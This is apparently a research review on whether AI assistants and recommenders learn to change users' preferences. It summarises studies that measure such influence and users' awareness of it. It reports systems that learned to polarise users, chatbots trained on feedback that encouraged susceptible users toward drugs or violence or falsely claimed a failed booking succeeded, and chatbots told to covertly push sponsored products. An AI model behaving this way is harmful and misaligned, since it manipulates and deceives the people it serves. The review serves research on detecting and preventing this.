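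Initial reward can keep people's preferences from changing, even though it looks safer. If Ruth had started using the assistant after a winter of watching videos every night, it would keep suggesting videos long after she would otherwise have tired of them. Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he was.

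Natural shifts reward allows for changes that would have happened anyway. It can still leave the poet unhappy, because without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to write. It also gives the assistant no reason to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Privileged reward can also leave the poet unhappy, and it requires somebody to decide first which preferences are correct.

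Constrained real-time reward forbids the assistant from changing the course of a person's preferences. That rules out the videos, but it would also rule out walks if they made Ruth fonder of walking. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy this constraint allowed was to do nothing. Myopic reward stops the assistant from planning ahead, which makes it less capable and still leaves some incentive to change what the user wants.

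ParetoUD, their own proposal, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could reach. It then discards any accepted policy if another is better under some of those preferences and worse under none. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because any conspiracy theory is worse than doing nothing by his original preferences. In Ruth's case both plans pass, since even a video is better than silence by her preferences on the first evening, and the rule doesn't determine which plan to use. If she had disliked being offered videos at the start, the videos would fail.

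The examples from Carroll and colleagues, which they call simple, show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would with real people. They also assume that the assistant knows everyone's preferences perfectly, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice.

### Planning less far ahead

Ruth's assistant gains from videos only by planning ahead, so one remedy is to shorten its horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues explain why this works only partly. A short horizon removes any influence that takes longer than the horizon. It also makes influence less worthwhile when it lowers reward at first, as it does with Ruth. In her case, videos earn the same total reward as walks over three evenings and a higher total over four or more.

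The paper also proves a general result for simple cases in which one action permanently switches a person from one set of preferences to another. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the switch once its horizon is long enough.

But some influence brings immediate reward and does its damage later. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less next month. A system with a one-step horizon will always choose the headline, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

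A system can also change someone's preferences by accident and then exploit the result. Suppose Ruth's assistant plans only one evening ahead but occasionally tries a video to keep its estimates up to date, as bandit algorithms do. After two such tries, she accepts videos with probability 0.6. Videos are now the better choice for that evening, so the assistant switches to them and stays with them. Her probability of accepting a video eventually reaches 0.9, even though the assistant never planned to change her preferences.

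### A simulated recommender

In 2021, researchers simulated a recommender that learned to polarise its users. Its early suggestions made users' views more extreme, and later suggestions that catered to those views succeeded more consistently. *User Tampering* reports the experiment, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the result.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near the same point. The users gradually adjusted their tastes towards what they expected to see, following a rule adapted from economics. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them.

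The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the long term. They then scored the items that users chose in three ways:

| Engagement judged by | Immediate | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender's choices had the highest value when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. It had drawn users to one part of the circle. The short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, tastes drifted in the opposite direction.

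A recommender could learn to change what users want without experimenting on anyone. In another test, the researchers built a model of simulated users from logs of their interactions with earlier recommenders, then trained a long-term recommender on that model. When it was tested on the simulated users rather than on the model, the recommender scored 6.40 judged by their tastes at the time and −1.24 judged by their tastes at the start.

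Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that the system would act on its incentive, and they warn that real users may behave differently. Their results show what can happen if tastes are this easy to change. They also proposed penalising influence on users' tastes, and treated both the users' original tastes and their tastes under random recommendations as safe baselines for measuring it. The 2024 analysis showed, with cases such as the reluctant poet, that a system held to either baseline can still influence people badly.

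### Thumbs-up from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots rather than recommenders. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played its users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then repeated the cycle with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

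In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things such as drugs, theft or violence. When all the users rewarded encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users reward this encouragement. A short background text described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the text didn't call anyone gullible.

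When 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original. The researchers also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets but the booking tool failed. Removing the harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from claiming that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

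A single chatbot shared by all users learned all this. It needed only a description that distinguished susceptible people from others. An assistant that keeps notes on its users, or summaries of their sleep and mood, has such descriptions, although the experiment didn't test records of this kind.

In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned which users would reward it for agreeing. This doesn't show a chatbot changing what people want, because each conversation was a single exchange and the users already wanted to do the harmful thing. In another setting, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. This is closer to preference change, but those simulated users then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

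The researchers also tried rewarding the chatbot over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow influence over months. The researchers expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective.

The study by Williams and colleagues involved no real users, but they point to one from the same year that did. In it, Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings led language models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. This supports the general worry about using ratings as a reward. However, the study concerns what people believed about an answer, so it doesn't show that such training changes what people want.

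*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for assistants that learn what each person wants, but warns that they could gradually shift those wants in commercially or politically useful directions, which it calls "preference laundering". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and is concerned with large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system, especially if they leave the person worse off. It measures these shifts against a baseline policy, and accepts that the right baseline varies with a person's culture and stage of development.

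### Do these incentives apply to real assistants?

Many assistants don't learn from one user's responses over months. Google's health coach, for example, isn't known to change its policy in response to individual users. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a way to personalise a language model without retraining it. The method derives a direction from one user's past interactions, including corrections, and adds it to the model's internal calculations when the model answers. The method doesn't train the model to earn more approval later, so it creates no influence incentive of its own. If something else had changed Ruth's tastes, the model would still follow them.

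HeartSteps V2 plans ahead only to avoid sending too many prompts. It can't plan to make Ruth like walking more, because nothing in its plans represents how much she likes it.

This objection is strong for particular products but weaker for the companies that make them. Suppose a company runs two versions of a coaching assistant for six months and keeps the one whose users renewed their subscriptions more often. Although neither version planned beyond the next message, the company has selected for long-run effects on users. If one version got more renewals by making users more dependent on it, the company will keep that version.

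Real preferences may also be much harder to move than simulated ones. In the walk-and-video example, everything depends on the invented figure of 0.1. Over *N* evenings, videos beat walks only if each one raises Ruth's later acceptance by more than

$$\frac{0.2}{N-1}$$

The threshold is about two percentage points per video (0.022) over ten evenings, and about a twentieth of a percentage point (0.0005) over a year. Weak influence can therefore be worthwhile for a system that plans far enough ahead. But near the one-year threshold, videos would do worse than walks for about half the year before they did better, so a system that learned only from Ruth would probably stop choosing them too soon to detect the effect. A company with data on millions of people could detect it much more easily.

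Finally, users sometimes ask for such change. If the two activities were swapped, Ruth would start with a slight preference for videos, and each suggested walk would make her more willing to accept another. By the same arithmetic, the planning system would suggest walks, and by the tenth evening she would accept nine in ten. Many people who pay for a fitness coach would call that a success. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their examples and name teaching and therapy as cases where influence may be the assistant's main purpose. An influence incentive is therefore a reason to examine what a system does to people, but it isn't proof of harm. Judging the result would require knowing whether Ruth wanted to become someone who likes walks, which can't be learned from her acceptance rate.

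### If the reward were a pulse

Bodily signals would give the system a reward quickly and without the user choosing to provide it. Ruth might tap the thumbs-up once an evening, whereas a sensor that updates every five seconds provides 60 readings in five minutes. A system could try a phrase, detect a change in her pulse, and try another phrase within the same conversation. Influence that raises the reward within a minute falls within even a very short planning horizon, so limiting how far ahead the system plans would offer less protection.

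Ruth also decides whether to tap. She can withhold a tap from a message that pleased her but seemed pushy, and give one to advice she didn't enjoy hearing. She doesn't have the same control over her pulse. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues note that current methods for learning what people want already confuse lasting preferences with passing emotions and temptations. Heart rate would make that confusion worse, because it responds to the emotion but doesn't show whether the person endorses it. Measuring it wouldn't stop deception either, since a traveller who is falsely told that a failed booking went through will probably relax as well as give a thumbs-up.

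Wearable readings currently match reported stress too poorly for a system to easily learn which words calm Ruth, but it could still learn to change the readings themselves. Suppose the assistant is rewarded when her heart rate is low between seven and ten in the evening. Singing raises her pulse, so the assistant gains every time she skips choir. If it plans only for tonight, it has to persuade her again each Tuesday, but if it plans for the whole winter, it gains more by suggesting things that make her stop wanting to go.

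## Do people's preferences change with repeated use?

Suppose that by spring Ruth has stopped going to choir. Her assistant's log would show fewer outings on Tuesdays, but not whether she wants to sing less than she did in the autumn. Her choice could have changed for several reasons:

| What changed | In Ruth's case | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | She enjoys singing less | She stays at home even when she is rested and the assistant is silent |
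| Information | She has learned that late rehearsals cost her an hour's sleep | She goes back if rehearsals end earlier |
| Habit | Staying in is what she now does on Tuesdays | She goes, and enjoys it, if a friend comes to fetch her |
| Mood | She has been tired for a month | She goes back once she has recovered |

All four count as preference drift, but an assistant telling Ruth something true about her sleep is different from one dulling her liking for music. Asking her how much she likes singing helps to distinguish these cases, although a bad week can also lower her answer.

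To estimate how much of the drift an assistant has induced, researchers can assign people to two groups at random and compare how much each group changes:

$$\text{induced change} = (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{with assistant}} - (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{without}}$$

Ordinary drift, the season and answering the same survey twice should affect both groups about equally, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes these effects.

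### How much preferences change anyway

To build a realistic test for AI models, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) studied how often people's preferences change in *HorizonBench*. They asked 160 people to rate 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, in seven surveys about two weeks apart. The items ranged from spicy food and crowded places to taking risks and helping others at personal cost. The study did not give participants an AI assistant.

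In each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. Li and colleagues analysed 470 experiences that had happened or were under way, and counted how often between two and five of the six ratings had moved by a given amount:

| Minimum movement on the seven-point scale | Share of experiences |
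|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The rate of change therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Some one-point changes probably occurred only because a person hesitated between two numbers. Li and colleagues use the three-point threshold, which gives a rate of 17.5% (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%).

That figure may be too high for preferences in general, because participants chose the six they expected the experience to affect. It also doesn't show that the experiences caused the changes. Li and colleagues left out plans that people had delayed or cancelled, so the calculation doesn't compare these changes with changes over a fortnight without the planned experience.

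The sample was also unusual. About 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, nearly all were under 40, and 87.5% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. People who rate things for a living may use a seven-point scale differently from Ruth, and at 41 she is older than almost all of them.

Even a rough figure helps researchers plan a trial. If 17.5% of people changed this much without an assistant and 25% did with one, they would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

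Economists disagree about whether such changes are changes in taste. Li and colleagues contrast two accounts. Stigler and Becker (1977) treat tastes as stable and attribute apparent changes to people's accumulated experience with a good. Loewenstein and colleagues (2003) describe a "projection bias", in which people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. If the second account is right, Ruth's forecast in the autumn is a poor guide to what she would have wanted by spring.

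An assistant may also fail to notice ordinary changes in a user's preferences. Li and colleagues gave 25 AI models six months of simulated conversations in which a life event changed a user's preference, but the user did not state the new one at the time. The models then had to pick the reply that suited the user now from five options. The best model chose correctly 52.8% of the time, on questions that the researchers had selected to be hard. When a preference had changed, an average of 29% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, improved by 11 to 22 percentage points when one added sentence stated the change.

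An assistant with this weakness might keep suggesting quiet evenings after Ruth had begun to want company. It is unknown whether such suggestions would keep an old preference from changing, because the simulated users in the test did not react to the models' answers.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that separates the effect of personalisation from that of repeated use. In the trial, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days asking a chatbot for relationship advice. They typed their messages, and the chatbot received no bodily signals.

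The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. One kept no information between days. Another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a profile based on a survey the person had completed beforehand about their personality, hobbies and life events.

Most of the changes during the week occurred in all three groups. People's feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first and fifth days. The effect size was *d* = 0.19 per session, which measures the change relative to the variation the statistical model doesn't explain. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points per session (*d* = 0.15 and 0.12, respectively). People also described their conversations as deeper and more intimate as the week went on (*d* = 0.12 per session).

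Personalisation had no detectable effect on any of these trends. It also made no clear difference to how friendly or creepy people found the chatbot, how much they regretted sharing information, or how capable they felt in general. In a separate task, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, and the personalised groups accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than the others. The trial could still have missed small effects. The results are compatible with memory raising or lowering average closeness by about a quarter of a point.

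Some attitudes and behaviour did differ between the groups:

- **Following advice.** After the first session, people were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice if they had the memory version (*d* = −0.35) or the survey version (*d* = −0.41). The gap narrowed over the week, most clearly for the survey version.
- **Sharing information.** The number of personal details people shared rose by 0.16 per session without personalisation and by a further 0.10 with memory (*d* = 0.08 for the difference). The memory group did not report more intimate conversations.
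- **Accepting plausible suggestions.** In the household-object task, the memory group accepted about half a suggestion more than the group without personalisation (*d* = 0.17).
- **Asking people for advice.** At the end, the survey group was more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation was (*d* = 0.29). A similar difference for friends was not statistically clear.

The first result can't be an effect of memory, because the memory version had no stored information to use on the first day. Its instructions to personalise replies may have put people off. In the experiment with hidden heart data, it was also hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the instructions. The results on sharing and plausible suggestions are tentative too, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of outcomes they tested.

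The last result comes closest to showing a change in what people want. By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Participants in the memory group and the group without personalisation had become less comfortable asking people, but the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot working from a long profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person.

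Participants also became more accepting of other people's use of chatbots. Agreement that it is fine to share intimate information with a chatbot rose by 0.74 points, and agreement that it is fine to seek friendship from one rose by 0.47. Agreement that it is fine to seek advice rose by only 0.17 points overall, and ended slightly lower in the personalised groups than in the other group.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. People's answers may also have changed because they grew used to the surveys or became more willing to discuss their relationships.

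### Choosing between an AI and a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a preference more directly in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers instructed both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive.

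Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference was clear even among people who had originally wanted a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences or choices influence later ones.

The gap of almost 25 points seems to come mostly from people moving towards humans. The sizes of the groups in the final analysis of 944 people make it possible to work out what each group had wanted at the start:

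| Talked to | Chose an AI beforehand | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| A person | 62.2% | 45.5% |

A conversation with a stranger apparently changed more people's minds than a conversation with an AI did. However, the two questions were worded slightly differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable, and there was no control group that had no conversation.

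New information explains much of this. After talking to a person, participants rated human listeners as 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale than they had expected. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than expected. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI now rated its support as highly as people who had chosen an AI did at the start. They may still have wanted the same things, such as understanding without judgement, but changed their minds about who could provide them.

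However, they did not generally prefer the experience. Only people who had wanted an AI rated AI conversations clearly better than human ones. The comparison also favoured the AI, because the human listeners were other participants who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. The result may therefore not apply to Ruth, whose alternative to her assistant is a friend from choir.

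### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

To see whether preferences also change over weeks, Shi and colleagues analysed a trial conducted with OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The trial used no bodily signals. The researchers randomly assigned people to daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics, or conversations about anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could select more than one option.

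These are the same 981 people as in a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI (Fang and colleagues), which covers other outcomes, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

| Conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

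This is the most informative of the longer trials because it included a non-personal group, whose members used the same chatbot for the same number of days and answered the same surveys. Their preferences hardly changed. Relative to the change in that group, the personal group's willingness to choose AI rose by 12.8 percentage points and its willingness to choose a human fell by 8.8 points. Since everyone used a chatbot, these differences estimate the effect of talking about personal matters.

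In the open-ended group, willingness to choose AI rose by 9.5 points, significantly more than in the non-personal group, although Shi and colleagues classified only about a tenth of the open-ended group's conversations as emotional support. This complicates the statement in their abstract that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The open-ended group's willingness to choose a human fell by 5.4 points, but this was not significantly different from the change in the non-personal group. Ordinary use, with an occasional personal conversation, may be enough to make people more willing to choose AI without clearly making them less willing to choose a human.

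The three groups were not well matched at the start. Before the first conversation, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce in groups of about 330. People may have left the study unevenly. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, because some dropped out and the researchers excluded others for reasons such as missing daily tasks. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial preferences, but that can't correct for every difference among the remaining participants.

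The change in preference was also associated with what was said in the conversations. People whose chatbot validated their feelings one standard deviation more often than average had about twice the odds of choosing AI at the end, after adjustment for initial preference and topic. Affection from the chatbot and users' descriptions of their problems had similar associations. The researchers did not vary these behaviours at random, so people who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided in it more and received more sympathy in return.

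The day 28 survey came at the end of a month of daily use. It doesn't show whether the new preference lasted, or whether anyone who selected "chatbot" talked to a friend less. Studies in this area rarely follow up with participants after exposure ends. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 120 people a week after they saw manipulative replies, but it tracked composite scores for trust and compliance, not preferences.

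### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to affirm a user's views whether or not the views deserve it, could make other people seem less satisfying by comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations and used no bodily signals.

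People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the agreeable chatbot than among those who used the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). This is weak evidence that people's preferences changed, because the question was about the particular chatbot each participant had used. Someone may reasonably rate a pleasant adviser above a bland one without any change in what they want. The difference also appeared early and then persisted, so it doesn't suggest a preference that kept growing.

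The result for satisfaction is more informative because it concerns the people in participants' lives rather than the chatbot. Average satisfaction with social contact was 5.51 out of 7 in the agreeable group and 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20), but Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this only as an exploratory measure. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, felt about equally well understood by them, and did not differ in their willingness to admit they might be wrong.

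Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeable chatbot raised the standard by which people judged others. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot. In the agreeable group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked the narrower gap to the lower satisfaction. This link fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved, not how well understood participants felt.

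Participants also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, although it remembered nothing. This result and the DeepMind trial suggest that a sense of closeness can develop without personal data. How a chatbot uses that closeness may matter more than how much it knows about the user. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

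### Assistants that use wearable data

None of these trials took bodily measurements. A brief search found no study that tracked people's preferences over months of advice from an assistant that uses wearable data. The search did not cover older research on ordinary activity trackers, which may contain evidence that such devices change what people value in exercise, food or sleep.

The nearest match was *HiMe* (2026), which describes a personal health agent connected to users' wearable devices. Nine people used it for two months and then rated it from 1 to 5. They gave its unprompted messages 4.56 on average, and some said its sleep and recovery reports had drawn them back to data they had been overlooking. The lowest score, 4.00, was for the fit of its personal plans, which a few people found slow to adapt when their routine changed. These ratings measure satisfaction at the end of the two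 months, so they can't show whether people's preferences had changed.

Coaching studies usually ask about things related to preference, such as intention, rather than preference itself. In a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people in physical activity, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) asked participants whether they intended to follow its recommendation over the next seven days and how confident they were that they could. Ruth could intend to follow the recommendation, feel confident that she could, and still dislike walking. In the five-week experiment with false step counts, people who saw a low count ate less healthily, but that was a change in behaviour and may have reflected discouragement more than a change in their taste in food.

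Long studies of wearables also lose participants. He and colleagues cite a ten-month field study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week. Suppose 100 people start such a study, 38 rate their liking for exercise at 6 out of 7, and the other 62 rate it at 3. The average is 4.1. If the 62 leave, the average rises to 6, although nobody's liking for exercise has changed. Researchers therefore have to compare each person's answers with their earlier ones and keep surveying those who stop wearing the device.

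Some of the evidence from chatbots probably applies to wearable assistants too. A wearable assistant that talks to Ruth every day about her sleep and tension is having personal conversations with her, and the 28-day trial suggests that she would become more willing to bring it personal problems. That could happen even if its readings were wrong, since the chatbots in these trials had no readings.

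The small effects of personalisation are harder to generalise to assistants that read the user's body. Akbulut and colleagues gave their chatbots information that people had deliberately provided, and did not ask the chatbots to infer anything more. An assistant that concludes from Ruth's pulse that she is tense is using something she never told it. She might find that more intrusive than a remembered conversation, or more convincing because it comes from a sensor. Five days was also too short to reveal the slow changes that formal models predict for systems that plan ahead, and the researchers did not train the chatbots on participants' responses during the trial.

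These studies also mostly measured preferences about the assistant itself, such as whether to ask it for advice or confide in it, and not how much people liked singing, walking or spicy food. If Ruth comes to prefer her assistant to a friend when she has had a bad day, she might see less of the choir, but she might equally keep singing every Tuesday and talk to the assistant when she gets home. A trial could distinguish these outcomes by asking about the 52 everyday preferences from Li and colleagues' surveys as well as whom people would rather talk to.

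## Why is the influence hard for the user to notice?

A trial can compare people who have an assistant with people who don't, but Ruth has only her own evenings to go by, and even an observant user would find those hard to judge. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots, writing tools and simple algorithms that don't read bodily signals. The exception is a set of interviews with people who wear fitness trackers.

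### The message Ruth never sees

When the assistant suggests a quiet evening, Ruth can't tell what it would have sent without her pulse data, or whether it would have sent anything. The message mentions her readings, so she knows they played a part, but they may also have determined its timing or tone. If they did, and nobody has told her or she can't perceive it, this is covert adaptation.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Without steering, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book. When a search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to push those books.

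Only 22% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias or promotion. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its aim, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only about 15% noticed anything. People who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted, so the main difficulty was suspecting anything at all. A warm recommendation reads the same whether or not someone has paid for it, and each shopper had only one conversation.

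### Explaining one's own choices

Ruth may not be able to tell why she stayed at home, even if she asks herself. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked passers-by to pick the best. People chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

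Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by working out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. If Ruth says she stayed in because she was tired, she may be right, but her confidence doesn't show that she has detected the cause.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when the outcome of their choice is changed. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and no more than 26% even when later reports of suspicion were counted. Some justified their choice by a detail found only in the face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

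In a later experiment, people who had received the wrong photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Defending a choice they hadn't made seems to have changed what they preferred.

Most people care little about strangers' faces, but Ruth would surely notice if someone swapped her choir for a chess club. An assistant can influence her explanation for staying in without such a swap. If it tells her "Your readings suggest a tiring day", she has a plausible reason, which she may later repeat as her own.

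### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others used a tool based on GPT-3, an early language model, that offered to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the tool to argue either for or against social media.

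People using the favourable tool were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical tool had a similar effect in the other direction. Few people simply let the tool write for them. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and took 11.5% whole from its suggestions.

A survey afterwards found a smaller change in opinion. Among people who had used the favourable tool, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each version of the tool shifted opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary between people.

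Most people thought the suggestions were balanced. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the tool's slant noticed it, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the tool had influenced their argument. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023): "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

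Some of the influence may have been ordinary learning, since a suggestion can contain a good argument that the writer hadn't considered. But the posts leaned towards the view in the tool's suggestions from the first sentence. If arguments had convinced people, the effect would probably have grown as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues therefore doubt that new information explains all of the influence.

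Naaman and colleagues published a larger follow-up in March 2026, with over 2,500 people writing about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale than people who saw no biased suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

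The researchers also told people about the bias, either before or after the task, but "nothing helped", Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

### Warnings that work

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. More specific disclosures have worked better.

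A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its persuasive goal. This disclosure halved the effect, but the group's support for the position still rose by 6.3 points.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some participants, on-screen labels disclosed manipulative tactics such as flattery as they occurred and explained what aim the tactics could serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who saw no labels.

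Before the main experiment, 12 people tried an early version. One recalled feeling that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". That version also had a side panel with examples of what an assistant without the hidden aim might have said, a comparison Ruth lacks. People rarely opened the panel, and the researchers removed it.

Specific warnings don't always work. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each of them "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly below the 61.2% without labels. The low stakes may explain why the warning had no significant effect. Chance decided which books were sponsored, so a promoted book was on average as good as any other, and people had little reason to resist. People may resist more when they learn that a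 chatbot is working against their opinions or interests.

Users who think less of an assistant can still be influenced by it. In the experiment with hidden heart data, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive once they knew about the sensing, but their opinions moved towards its position about as often as before. All these studies measured influence soon after the conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. This could happen to Ruth, who would see hers every evening.

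### Change too gradual to feel

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured a bias as it grew in people's judgements. People briefly saw sets of 12 faces and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad. After each answer, people saw the judgement of an AI that said "more sad" about 65% of the time, and could then change their answer.

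The researchers tracked the answers that people gave before seeing the AI's answer for each set. People called 50.7% of the sets more sad in the first block of trials with the AI, and 61.4% in the sixth and last. Each block had 50 trials, so people gave about one more "sad" answer in each block than in the one before, and no single answer would have seemed odd to anyone. When people knowingly saw other people's judgements instead of the AI's, their bias did not grow.

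A second experiment tested whether people recognise such influence. The researchers asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms: one accurate, one erratic, and one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. The biased algorithm shifted people's estimates by about two points. In relative terms, this change in bias was as large as the improvement in accuracy from the accurate algorithm. Yet people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

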